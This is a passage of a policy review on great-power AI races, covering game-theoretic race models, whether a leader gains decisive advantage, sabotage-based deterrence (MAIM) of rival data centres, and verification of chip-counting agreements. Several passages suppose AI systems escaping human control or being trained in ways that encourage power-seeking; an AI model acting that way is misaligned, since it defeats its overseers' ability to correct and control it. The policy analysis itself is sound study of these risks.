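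In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Capable teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble, so each chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
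| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

The pattern has exceptions. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 56 per cent risk, which falls to 42 per cent if they also know each other's. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams gamble and it is unlikely that all five will be weak.

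The effect of sharing information depends largely on what competitors learn, so it would be rash to conclude that states should keep their progress secret. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, among work on promoting cooperation, in this case by changing what competitors know. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are, so they know how close the race is. A government deciding whether to hold back also wants to know how careful its rival is being, and learning that the rival is careful could calm a race.

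Much of the danger in the model comes from enmity, which is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. A government that thinks disaster ten times as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.1. For two fully informed teams with µ at 2, that lowers the risk from 42 per cent to about 5 per cent. The model is therefore alarming mainly if the competitors consider defeat nearly as bad as disaster. It also gives no team the option of not building AI, so it explains how reckless a race would be but not why a state would enter one.

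### One race or many rounds

The game that Abraham and colleagues devised for RAND does offer a choice about entering. Each country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The earlier example, with prizes of 100 and 20, a one-in-four chance of winning for a country that holds back alone and an expected cost of haste of 10, gives these expected payoffs, with Country 1's first:

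| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Both countries accelerate and each gets a payoff of 50, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. Greater harm from accelerating can make mutual restraint stable, but it never makes holding back alone worthwhile. This is the strongest support for the view that rational states will race.

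Playing the game over many rounds changes the incentives. AGI has a probability *p* of not arriving in each round. The countries earn money and other benefits from ordinary improvements in AI while they wait. Each gets *C* per round if both keep to the baseline pace and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*.

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country chooses a pace at the start and sticks to it. With *A* and *B* as the values of arriving first and second, *x* as the slower country's chance of being first and *c* as the cost of haste, mutual restraint is stable if

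[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With the figures above and a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in any round, the left side is about 1.1, so keeping to the baseline pace would have to earn at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. This could happen if haste led to accidents and a public backlash, but more often the faster country would presumably have the better products to sell. Repetition by itself can therefore make restraint harder. If accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than keeping to the baseline pace, restraint is stable only when the cost of haste exceeds 38, compared with 20 when the game is played once.

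It helps if each country can respond to what the other did before. Under a rule that game theorists call a "grim trigger", both keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Rearranging the RAND result, neither country will cheat if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country that cheats loses from a hasty race, and the right side is what it gains before its rival notices. Suppose *C* is 5, *D* is 4 and *F* is 7. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the loss is 19 and the gain is 4.7, so cooperation is stable. If the chance is 50 per cent, the loss is 11 and the gain is 11.5, so a rational country cheats.

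Cooperation is therefore easiest when AGI is probably some way off, when countries do better in the meantime by all holding back than by all racing, and when reaching AGI first isn't worth vastly more than reaching it second. The countries must also be able to detect cheating, or the threat of retaliation won't deter it. The dependence on *p* is worrying because the chance of a breakthrough may well rise as the technology improves, and restraint that had lasted for years could then collapse just when AGI came within reach. Abraham and colleagues hold *p* constant and leave a changing *p* to future work.

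Root (2026), another RAND researcher, is more pessimistic and finds that repeated play worsens the rivalry in a model of the United States and China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best individually by sabotaging the other. Sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike also worsen the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems to others.

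### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The case for racing depends heavily on the gap between first and second place. In the one-round RAND game, if second place were worth 80 instead of 20, a country would gain 5 instead of 20 by racing while its rival held back. An expected loss of 10 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Critics have therefore focused on whether the winner could dominate everyone else.

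James Fearon makes the fullest case that AI could make a country far richer and better armed without making it safe to invade a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he explains that before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict its worst damage on the enemy's cities, so a large population and economy protected a country well. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares past wars between major powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win.

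To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts AI could make such a strike possible. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

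Meanwhile the defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose between plans by a private coin toss. Fearon passes on a suggestion to move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, if AI made them easy to find in the oceans. A perfect defence looks even harder to achieve, since an attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably or do without missiles. Worry about American missile defences already seems to have helped persuade Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

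Fearon's argument is convincing for a slow contest between well-prepared nuclear powers, but less so for a sudden leap, because countermeasures take time and, as he accepts, their speed depends on politics and organisation. He also accepts that new AI weapons might help a country seize territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities for. China, for instance, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally lack the protection of nuclear deterrence.

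He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He replies that if we imagine any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing would not make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with powers like that. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it supports caution about superintelligence at least as much as racing to build it.

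Another doubt is whether a state could build and keep a large lead, since a small one may not be enough to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that large leads are hard to build if each improvement takes more resources than the last, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Such leads are also hard to keep because AI companies are vulnerable to spies. The companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a computer security scale where level 5 means holding off the best-equipped foreign spies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no quick fix could raise them to level 4 or 5. An army also needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which better software doesn't manufacture.

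Arbel and Tokson give examples of how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its own, which they allegedly collected through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts in more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

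They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, notably in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and know-how that engineers can't simply write down. This exception matters for AI chips because a country that cannot keep its algorithms secret might still keep a lead in computing power. A lead in hardware may therefore be the one most worth winning.

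The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself. If each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly, a lead of a few months might grow too large for rivals to close. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this down, and they think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure. They note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of self-improvement.

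Even if AI does leap ahead, a fast leap increases the risk of losing control, as Katzke and Futerman describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has an advantage only while its people control the AI. A state that counts on self-improvement to win the race must therefore also count on keeping control of the AI.

### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre objected to the phrase "arms race" mainly because military spending on AI was far below the level that scholars require for one. Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" itself, because competition in AI has no finishing line, whereas the space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians should say so openly if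 that is what they mean by winning.

Some of the two countries' behaviour doesn't look much like a race either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were giving away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. In public, at least, China has not behaved as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied how people talk about AI competition and found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors".

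This is reasonable evidence against an all-out race between governments but weaker evidence against a dangerous competition, because private companies do most of the work and a secret military project would leave few public traces.

Scharre himself thinks that armed forces can take reckless shortcuts without being in an arms race. His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow pattern caused a crash that killed 19 people. Accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths in the American armed forces between 2006 and 2020, and Scharre says that commanders regard such losses as tragic but unavoidable. This counts against the hope that military caution will keep unsafe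 AI out of service, although losing an aircraft is far less serious than losing control of a superintelligence.

He also describes a competition in speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its enemies let machines make decisions and those machines were faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more of its forces just to keep up, until events moved too quickly for anyone to control. Automated trading can similarly make stock prices plunge within moments. Regulators can halt trading when that happens, but no regulator has that power over states.

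The racing view requires only that each side takes risks it would otherwise avoid because it fears falling behind, so whether the competition is called an arms race matters less to that view than it may seem. The name may still have effects of its own. Scharre advises governments not to talk about an AI arms race because such talk encourages others to cut corners. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that it can create the security dilemma it is supposed to describe, as each country takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

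### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Even if Fearon is right and no country can gain a decisive advantage from AI, states might still race, because governments act on what they believe, as they did in 1914. Leaders who wrongly think that second place means subjugation will race just as hard as if it were true.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller and the AI policy writer Miles Brundage warn that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners on safety.

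This is the most effective reply to Fearon, but it weakens the claim that a race is inevitable. Governments can change their minds about what AI will do, so if mistaken fears keep the competition going, better information could slow it down.

The contributors disagree about how to get that information. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess what the others can do. A faster and more open race might be safer because states would soon know each other's capabilities. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since fierce competition is already leading companies to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a further reason to doubt Kreps's proposal. Openness would reassure governments if it showed that nobody was close to a decisive advantage, but it could make two bitter rivals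 more reckless if it showed that they were nearly level.

### What would settle the argument

The length of a lead is the easiest thing to measure. DeepSeek took about four months to follow o1. If followers keep catching up this quickly while AI takes over more of AI research, the fear of a permanent winner will look exaggerated. If followers with similar numbers of chips start falling further behind, self-improvement is probably producing the kind of lead that Arbel and Tokson doubt, and the case for racing will be much stronger.

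It would be harder to learn whether a lead in AI threatens nuclear deterrence, because a navy that had learned to track missile submarines would be unlikely to announce it. Outsiders would have to look for the countermeasures that Fearon predicts, such as new hiding places, more decoys and new ways of delivering warheads. If states adopted these quickly and cheaply, he would be largely right. If a nuclear power began keeping its missiles on hair-trigger alert because it could no longer hide them, that would be strong evidence that he was wrong.

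The RAND game and the model of Roussel and colleagues also differ on how much danger a second racer adds. Nobody has measured this quantity, which determines whether holding back alone can ever be worthwhile. Records of accidents and skipped tests could help estimate it, especially if they showed whether developers test less when a competitor is close behind.

Leaders' speeches are a poor guide to what they privately believe, because a government may talk about a race to win funding or fend off regulation. The most telling evidence would be how a government behaved once it had good reason to think its rival had slowed down. If it kept accelerating, it would be acting as a state does in a prisoner's dilemma. If it slowed down too, the two countries would have been in a stag hunt, racing mainly because they distrusted each other.

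## Restraint kept by the threat of sabotage

In most models of an AI race, each state can only race or hold back. But a state that has fallen behind can also try to sabotage the leader's project. If governments expect their rivals to do that, a bid for dominance may not be worth starting.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this idea central to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

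### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that a country's rivals would see its bid for superintelligence as a threat to their existence. They conclude that the rivals would disable the project without waiting to learn whether its owner could control it. A government that expects this sabotage has much less reason to start such a project.

Rivals would escalate in steps, first spying on the leader's project, then using cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and attacking data centres physically only if milder measures failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which calls this arrangement a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, also lists destroying chip supply chains among the extreme measures. Gradual escalation gives the leader several chances to stop before a physical attack.

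*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that sabotage is feasible. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down while its competitors carried on.

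MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that states are already in this situation by default, because they have the motive and the means to sabotage each other. The recommendation is that governments make the threat a steadier deterrent by telling each other which projects they would not tolerate and how their response would escalate. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals took alarm. In time, inspections could replace some of the spying.

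Little public evidence supports the prediction so far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China seems to think this way yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spies and military hackers need little reason to watch rival projects and prepare attacks on them. Such preparations may therefore exist in secret, but they can't hold back leaders who aren't thinking about the threat.

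### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD rests on each side's threat to destroy an attacker with a second strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy list seven features that make this threat work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. Much of the comparison below is theirs.

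| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What provokes a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project is finished |
| **What the response does** | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or disables the project |
| **How rivals detect the provocation** | They can see missiles coming | They have to infer progress from incomplete intelligence |
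| **How likely the response is to work** | Almost certain | Uncertain, since owners can rebuild or move |
| **What has to stay secure** | Each side's retaliatory weapons | Nothing, and the projects have to stay exposed |
| **Whether the technology could act alone** | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape control |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. They argue that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need forces that can survive an attack. It also does not have to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will prevent a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. They also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymous sabotage can deter through the damage it does, but it is a poor warning.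 If a training run fails and its owner can't tell sabotage from an engineering fault, nobody learns what a rival won't tolerate.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear powers stayed at peace because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas under MAIM striking first is the normal way to keep order. A defender of MAIM could answer that MAD also depended on vulnerability, because each side's cities stayed exposed. But a government can leave its cities undefended without weakening its missiles. A data centre that trains the most capable AI is itself the possible weapon, so leaving it exposed is a much larger concession.

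*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the cost of a nuclear war and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is at least

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is rational only if the prize is at least about 12, while one with a 10 per cent chance requires a prize of at least 910. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make striking irrational.

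Nothing plays this role in the model's race to artificial general intelligence. As in Ash's objection, a state that waited could not retaliate against a rival with a working system, and it would also be ruined if that rival lost control. MAIM is meant to deter states from going first by threatening to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. For that to work, rivals have to detect the project, recognise that it has crossed a line, be able to stop it in time, and convince its owner beforehand that they would.

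### Seeing the project

A large data centre is hard to hide, but rivals also need to know what its owner is doing inside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by Jason Ross Arnold, makes the fullest case that they often won't know. Counting chips can mislead, because a better algorithm may matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

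Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that may be over before spies can report them. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites, and Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate. Closer spying is also dangerous, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the means to overtake it.

The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new kind of model that put China ahead. Arnold fears that each side would decide to attack first because the other might attack on a false alarm.

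Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would misjudge one another anyway, but the consequences may differ. A government that overestimates its rival in an ordinary race will probably spend more on AI, while one that has also adopted a doctrine of sabotage has a plan of attack ready. Their reply works only if governments would turn to sabotage even if no one had recommended it, and that prediction still lacks evidence.

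### Drawing the line

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because if the leader advances in small enough steps, no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja would forbid an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, but allow AI that only assists human researchers. In a later analysis, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds even this boundary fuzzy, because the two cases lie on a continuum. AI agents already do much of the engineering, so a developer could hand over the remaining decisions one by one while keeping a few employees nominally in charge throughout.

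Threats may deter without precise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would be shot down.

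These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they are easier cases than AI research because both sides can date a blackout or an aircraft's intrusion. Rivals watching AI gradually take over research would have to agree that something intolerable had happened, even though the latest month looked much like the one before. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and that an early, mild act of sabotage could show that a limit had been passed. That might well work between governments that had discussed their limits, but a government that had never heard of the limit might see the sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

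### Stopping it in time

The time rivals would have for sabotage depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks an intelligence recursion could run its course within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If it turned out to be faster, states could forbid some earlier activity instead, though that would probably block more harmless research.

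Even with enough warning, sabotage might fail. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, was one of the first criticisms of MAIM. It argued, in Mazarr's summary, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging ones have been rare, even in wars involving the countries best at them. The owner of a damaged data centre can also rebuild it or move training elsewhere. This is harder when chips are scarce, which is one reason concentrated hardware makes MAIM more plausible.

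Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat would deter a determined state at all. The state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose it gains 100 if it succeeds, loses 10 by trying, and loses a further 5 if it is sabotaged. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 86 per cent. If sabotage also brought sanctions or fighting that raised the further loss to 50, a chance above 60 per cent would be enough to deter it. Deterrence therefore requires either very reliable sabotage or a punishment much worse than losing the project.

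Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race despite the threat of sabotage, but argue that the threat would still be useful. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it rejected talks and fortified its data centres after several warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. But by then the threat would have failed to stop the state from racing, and its rivals would have to decide whether to carry it out.

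### Making the threat believable

A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would take that risk to stop an American project whose effects it could only guess at. Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous, because the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as a success for vague deterrence. If that threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres by deterring the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

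International custom also favours the leader, because training an AI model is a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something apparently harmless. They think either might attack if it clearly saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect customs to change as governments understand the danger. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage against it as self-defence.

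Beliefs would matter a great deal in such a crisis. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario of a RAND exercise, participants advised on how the United States should respond to a Chinese project close to artificial general intelligence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that their views on the advantage of being first shaped how seriously they considered measures that could upset the military balance. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were more willing to act against China's AI. An exercise is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it suggests that advisers with the same intelligence could disagree about whether to sabotage a rival's project or wait.

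MAIM therefore needs leaders on both sides to believe in it already. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat a warning from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. China is a plausible example. Delaney reports that influential people there are more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might not react until too late.

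Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

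Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The calculation is useful nonetheless because it shows how someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

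In 2026 two of the three RAND critics helped develop alternatives. Under Mazarr's, called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest enough in intelligence gathering and AI to avoid being surprised or left far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and defending its data centres, improving computer security and preparing to recover from disasters. An attacker could then expect to gain little and face retaliation.

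Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a similar lesson from the Cold War. To "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against the new weapons that AI might give its enemies. Jackson (RAND, July 2026) adds that if harmful AI incidents become common, a country that copes well with them could have an advantage even if it loses the sprint.

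These proposals fit Horowitz's finding that states with secure nuclear forces have less reason to take risks. They also assume that AI will advance gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they have military effects. On that view, there would be no single moment when a rival had to attack or submit. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that self-improving AI could produce a sudden leap, a country might survive every attack on its data centres and still be overpowered.

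Resilience would also do little to slow the development of dangerous AI. Frelinger and Mueller state that Rideout is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. Mazarr mostly uses "restraint" to mean leaving a rival's projects alone and not using AI to subjugate others. Both strategies could therefore prevent a war while leaving each country free to train a system that escapes its control. Some of their measures would make other kinds of restraint harder, because a government that scatters and conceals its data centres will find it difficult to reassure anyone about how it is using them.

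### Restraint, attack or concealment

On this evidence, MAIM would most likely result in concealment by the leader and low-level sabotage by its rivals. Suppose, for example, that a rival government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination by the leader. A cyberattack with an even chance of stopping the leader's project and a 1-in-200 chance of leading to nuclear war is justified if the government thinks the project is more than 2 per cent likely to bring domination. A missile strike with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war is justified only above 50 per cent. A rational state might therefore hack on a mere suspicion but hold back from missiles unless it thought domination more likely than not. Stealing the leader's model could be even more attractive, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

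The leader can weaken the threat of sabotage by hiding its work, advancing in small steps, fortifying its data centres or promising to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a policy as an option for the United States and call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. Leaving a project exposed makes sense only if the leader values stability more than victory and trusts that its rivals are exposed too.

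Preventive attack is less likely than concealment, but concealment could make it more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the intended target. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

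The threat of sabotage is most likely to produce real restraint when the leading state already fears losing control of its own system. It would then lose less by backing down, and Delaney suggests that it could present the decision as a safety measure instead of a surrender. China would probably have to limit its own AI in return. The threat gives a hesitant government a second reason to stop, besides the fear of catastrophe on which the restraint argument relies.

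Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint based on the threat of sabotage to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They are also unsure whether the delay would make AI safer. Researchers would have more time to work on control, but each state would want systems that could outwit a powerful adversary, and training AI to do this could encourage it to seek power.

They think deterrence would be most useful if it gave states more time to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence and cooperation should be combined, and argue that wary rivals would not accept limits on AI unless they could detect and stop a violation. But a state that left its own data centres open to attack would want proof that its rival had done the same, and spies alone are unlikely to provide it.

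## Restraint kept by agreement and inspection

In a stag hunt, a state will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. Supporters of agreements think inspections can provide that confidence. Rational states would not have to trust each other if each could detect a violation in time to respond.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement of this kind called Plan A (summarised in Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, they stop developing more capable systems until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only at audited sites, so the plan restrains training as well as deployment.

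### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors need a rule to check against. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes one based on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a developer could break the agreement. Negotiators could define the threshold as a total number of calculations or as a computing speed. Inspectors would have to check all compute above it, and the agreement would have to list which chips count. The survey covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether anyone could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

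| What inspectors check | What they learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | How much compute a site has | Chips that never reached a declared site |
| **Data centres** | Where the large clusters are | Small sites working together |
| **Power, heat and network traffic** | Whether a site is busy | What it is computing |
| **Declared training runs** | How much compute a developer reports using | Undeclared runs and better algorithms |

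Counting chips is the easy part of verification. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections and continuous monitoring can confirm how many chips a data centre has and what type they are. Inspectors could then exempt sites too small for a large training run. But engineers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites, so a group of exempt data centres might together carry out a run that the agreement forbids.

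Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. Switching them all off would be simple to check but very disruptive, since people depend on existing AI services. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish running a permitted model from training a forbidden one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would address this partly by limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would hamper training much more than answering separate questions. Chips that could run models but were very bad at training them would also help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that some of today's specialised chips for running models are still too good at training them.

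Inspectors cannot count improvements in algorithms as they can count chips. Each improvement that reduces the computing power needed to train a dangerous system makes the agreed threshold too high, and lowering the threshold gives inspectors many more sites to visit.

Hidden stocks are a problem even for careful inspectors. If a country had 5 million top-end chips and inspectors accounted for 98 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for several training runs on the scale of GPT-4. A hidden stock of that size matters less if dangerous systems need millions of chips, but it becomes more important as better algorithms reduce the number needed.

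### Openness can expose a state to attack

Arms control is rare even for weapons that are easier to count than AI chips, although rival states could negotiate the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no level of openness meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

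Inspection is risky because the information that verifies an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which describes a seminar by Vaynman.

Counting chips in commercial data centres should be fairly safe. These sites are already hard to hide, and according to the draft treaty, governments have often monitored private facilities continuously. Checking a training run is riskier, because an inspector who reads its records closely enough to rule out a forbidden experiment may also learn the developer's best methods, which are easier to copy than a chip factory. Military data centres are the hardest case, because the same machines may hold intelligence or war plans.

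*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of a technology. With AI, this means that states can't simply ban the chips, and inspectors must look more closely at how people use them. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore applies weakly to an agreement that limits only the number of chips, but strongly to one that limits how the chips are used.

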